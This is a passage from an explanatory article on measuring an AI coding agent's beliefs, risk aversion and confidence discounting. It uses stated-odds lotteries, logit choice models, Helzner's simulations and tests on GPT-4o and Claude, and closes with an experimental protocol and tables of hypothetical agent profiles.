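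If the agent might doubt the announced odds, *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* suggests building a lottery from the agent's own choices. The analyst looks for events that the agent treats as equally likely, by checking that it doesn't care which of them wins it the prize. If there are ten such events, and exactly one must happen, the agent believes there is a 60% chance that the one that happens will be among any given six.

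### Gambles with stated odds

Matching measures beliefs but not risk aversion, which an analyst can measure by offering the agent gambles with stated odds and the same stakes as the contracts. For the agent with a = 0.4, the gamble threshold should be 0.60 at $1 and 0.77 at $3. The log-odds gap between the task threshold and the gamble threshold is 1.0 at either stake. This gap equals b, so one stake is enough to measure b.

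Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave this combination a theoretical basis in 1963. In their version of subjective expected utility, an option yields a lottery with known odds in each state of the world, instead of a fixed payoff. Choices among lotteries identify the agent's utilities, and choices among options whose lotteries depend on the state identify its beliefs.

A test of risk attitude should use the same format as the agent's usual choices. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury asked people to choose between lotteries in a menu of ten pairs rather than name prices, because pricing can change the apparent attitude to risk. The same person can seem to like a lottery's risk when she names a high selling price and to dislike it when she names a low buying price. For an agent that accepts or declines contracts, the closest equivalent to a lottery is a contract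 settled by a random draw and described in the same words as its other contracts.

The main assumption is that the agent treats the two kinds of offer alike. If it has learned to be careful about code but not about lotteries, the gap between the thresholds will reflect that caution as well as b.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested how much such gambles help in a finite experiment. In the model, the log-odds that an agent picks one option over another from a menu equal the difference in their expected utilities multiplied by a number called sensitivity. The agent picks at random when sensitivity is zero, and nearly always picks the option with the highest expected utility when sensitivity is very high. Utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, so with three outcomes only the middle one's utility is unknown.

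Helzner first simulated choices with unstated odds. The model recovered sensitivity well, and its 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulated datasets, as expected. But the choices barely separated beliefs from utilities. Suppose the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. If an agent gives an option a 50% chance of a middle outcome with a utility of 0.4 and a 30% chance of the best outcome, the option's expected utility is 0.5. The expected utility is the same if the middle outcome, still at 50%, has a utility of 0.6 and the agent gives the best outcome a 20% chance.

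Adding lotteries with stated odds solves this in principle. Helzner proves that sufficiently varied lotteries identify both the utilities and the sensitivity, because the agent's beliefs about the uncertain options do not affect those choices. He then compares estimates from 50 uncertain choices with estimates from a mix of 25 uncertain choices and 25 lottery choices, using 100 simulations. The table shows how much the lotteries improved the estimates.

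| Measure | Change when lotteries replaced half the choices | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width of the interval for utility | 0.8% narrower | 0.6% to 1.2% narrower |
| Error in estimated utility | 0.3% smaller | 4.5% smaller to 4.0% larger |
| Error in estimated sensitivity | 8.1% larger | 6.8% smaller to 22.0% larger |

By contrast, doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in estimated sensitivity by 27%. Helzner concludes that even when a quantity can be identified in theory, a realistic amount of data may not be enough to measure it precisely.

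The result is less discouraging for the contract analyst than it looks. Half of Helzner's simulated agents had a sensitivity below 1. Such an agent picks the better of two options at most 62% of the time, even when its expected utility is higher by half the entire scale, so its choices are too erratic to reveal much. Helzner also didn't choose the lotteries to be informative. He suggests that a better design would offer a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, which would show directly whether the middle outcome's utility is above or below 0.5.

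Helzner also applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose among insurance claims to investigate and among gambles on urns with partly unknown contents. They did this about 300 times at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell as the temperature rose, from about 110 to 52 on the urns, and it declined similarly on the claims. Claude's results were inconclusive, and the experiment could not have reliably detected even an effect as large as GPT-4o's on the claims.

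That application used only the model of uncertain choices, without adding a set of stated-odds lotteries, so it doesn't show whether such lotteries would separate a real language model's beliefs from its utilities. It also couldn't have revealed the models' beliefs, because it had at least 64 unknown belief parameters and only 29 independent comparisons to estimate them from. The sensitivities were much higher than in most of the simulations, which suggests that stated odds might be more informative for real models, although Helzner cautions against comparing sensitivities across designs.

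His combined model also assumes the same sensitivity for both kinds of choice. If an agent calculates carefully when it sees the odds but answers more randomly about its own tasks, the model will misattribute the difference. Estimating two sensitivities would fix this but add another unknown.

### Random answers near the threshold

Real agents don't switch cleanly from declining to accepting. A logit choice rule allows for this by making the chance of acceptance rise smoothly:

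chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp[−k × (x − a × s − b)]),

where x is the stated log-odds and k measures how sharply the agent responds. At the threshold the chance is one half. With k = 2 and a threshold of 0.8, the agent accepts 25% of offers at a stated 70% and 84% at a stated 90%. An analyst who makes one offer at each of those levels has a 38% chance of seeing it accept at 70%, decline at 90%, or both.

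Errors of about five percentage points or less in the thresholds can badly distort the coefficient. The true thresholds in the stake example were 0.802 and 0.900. If the measured thresholds are 0.846 and 0.870 because of random error, the analyst gets a = 0.1 and b = 1.6, and concludes that the agent is almost risk-neutral but heavily discounts its confidence. If they are 0.750 and 0.924, he gets a = 0.7 and b = 0.4.

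Repeating the offers reduces these errors. With k = 2, eleven answers near a threshold leave a typical error of 0.3 in log-odds, the size of the errors just described, and a hundred answers reduce it to 0.1. Spreading the stakes also helps, since replacing the $3 offers with $5 offers halves the error in a for the same number of answers. Each repetition should start a new conversation, or the agent may copy its previous answer. If the agent gives the same answer every time, as it may at a temperature of zero, the analyst should vary the wording or use different tasks of similar difficulty. Repetition does not reduce a bias that affects every answer.

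Where randomness enters the formula also matters. Helzner cites a 2018 paper in which Apesteguia and Ballester showed that when noise acts on the gap in expected utility, greater risk aversion can imply more gambling. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing, with the utility curve u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a and a sensitivity of 1. It takes the gamble 38% of the time if a = 0.05 and 27% of the time if a = 0.2. But at a = 1 the rate is 38% again, because extra dollars add so little utility that the gap between the options shrinks and the agent's choice becomes more random. The log-odds formula avoids this because a higher a always raises the threshold.

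Smolin and Wilder used a rule of the same kind, in which the log-odds of acting rise linearly with the log-odds of the model's belief. Neither a more flexible curve nor a second hidden variable besides belief detectably improved their predictions.

### A protocol for a coding agent

An analyst could combine these methods as follows.

1. Have the agent attempt each of 100 coding tasks 20 times, and choose tasks that it solves sometimes but not always. Twenty attempts can leave a typical error of up to 11 percentage points in a task's success rate, but pooling ten similar tasks reduces it to about 3.5.
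2. In new conversations, ask for its confidence in each task ten times and average the log-odds.
3. In other conversations, ask it to choose between $1 if its code passes and $1 with a stated probability, from 5% to 95%. Tell it that it will have to write the code either way.
4. Offer each task as a contract at stakes of $1, $2, $3 and $5 each way, ten times per stake. Don't tell it to maximise profit or to be careful. Explain that no other contracts will follow and that it has enough money to cover a loss.
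5. Make the same offers with a random draw in place of the task, and state the odds.
6. Fit the logit rule to 80 of the tasks at $1, $2 and $3. Keep the other 20 tasks and all the $5 offers for testing.

The agent states its belief and makes its decision in separate conversations because asking for a belief can change the decision that follows. Yamin and colleagues note this effect in people too.

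The table shows possible results for six agents that all accept a $1 contract only when their stated confidence is at least about 80%.

| Explanation | Stated confidence required at $3 | Matching probability when it states 80% | Stated odds required at $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk aversion (a = 1.39) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Milder risk aversion (a = 0.4) and discounted confidence (b = 1.0) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
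| Discounted confidence alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Extra weight on the worse outcome | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dislike of broken code, equal to losing $3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A rule to accept coding work only at 80% confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Each row is different, but no single column distinguishes all six agents. An agent that also applied the 80% rule to lotteries would look like the one that gives extra weight to the worse outcome. If the rule came from the prompt, removing it would distinguish the two agents.

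The success rates from the first step show whether the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the agent in the second row has a matching probability of 60% on a group of tasks. If it solves 60% of them, it knows its chances and overstates them only when asked. If it solves 40%, its coefficient is still 0.4, but it overestimates its chances when it chooses, and its principal will lose money on some of the contracts it accepts.

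The held-out offers test whether the fitted numbers are stable. For the agent in the second row, the formula predicts that at $5 it will require a stated confidence of 95% on tasks and stated odds of 88% on random draws. If its thresholds at $5 are the same as at $3, the agent is probably not responding to the size of the stakes, and the coefficient reflects only the range tested. If they are much higher than predicted, either the exponential curve is the wrong shape or the agent trusts itself less when more is at stake. The random draws would help to decide between these two explanations, since they don't depend on the agent's trust in itself.

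The predictions should also beat a baseline that uses only the agent's acceptance rate at each stake, because that baseline will predict well for any agent that accepts nearly everything. Strong models may well pass this test. Smolin and Wilder fitted their rule to decisions framed in two ways, such as bets and stated thresholds, and used it to predict decisions framed in a third. For the most capable models, it ranked the cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but it did significantly worse for weaker models. If an agent fails the test, the analyst should report its acceptance rate at each combination of stake and success rate, and leave out the coefficient.
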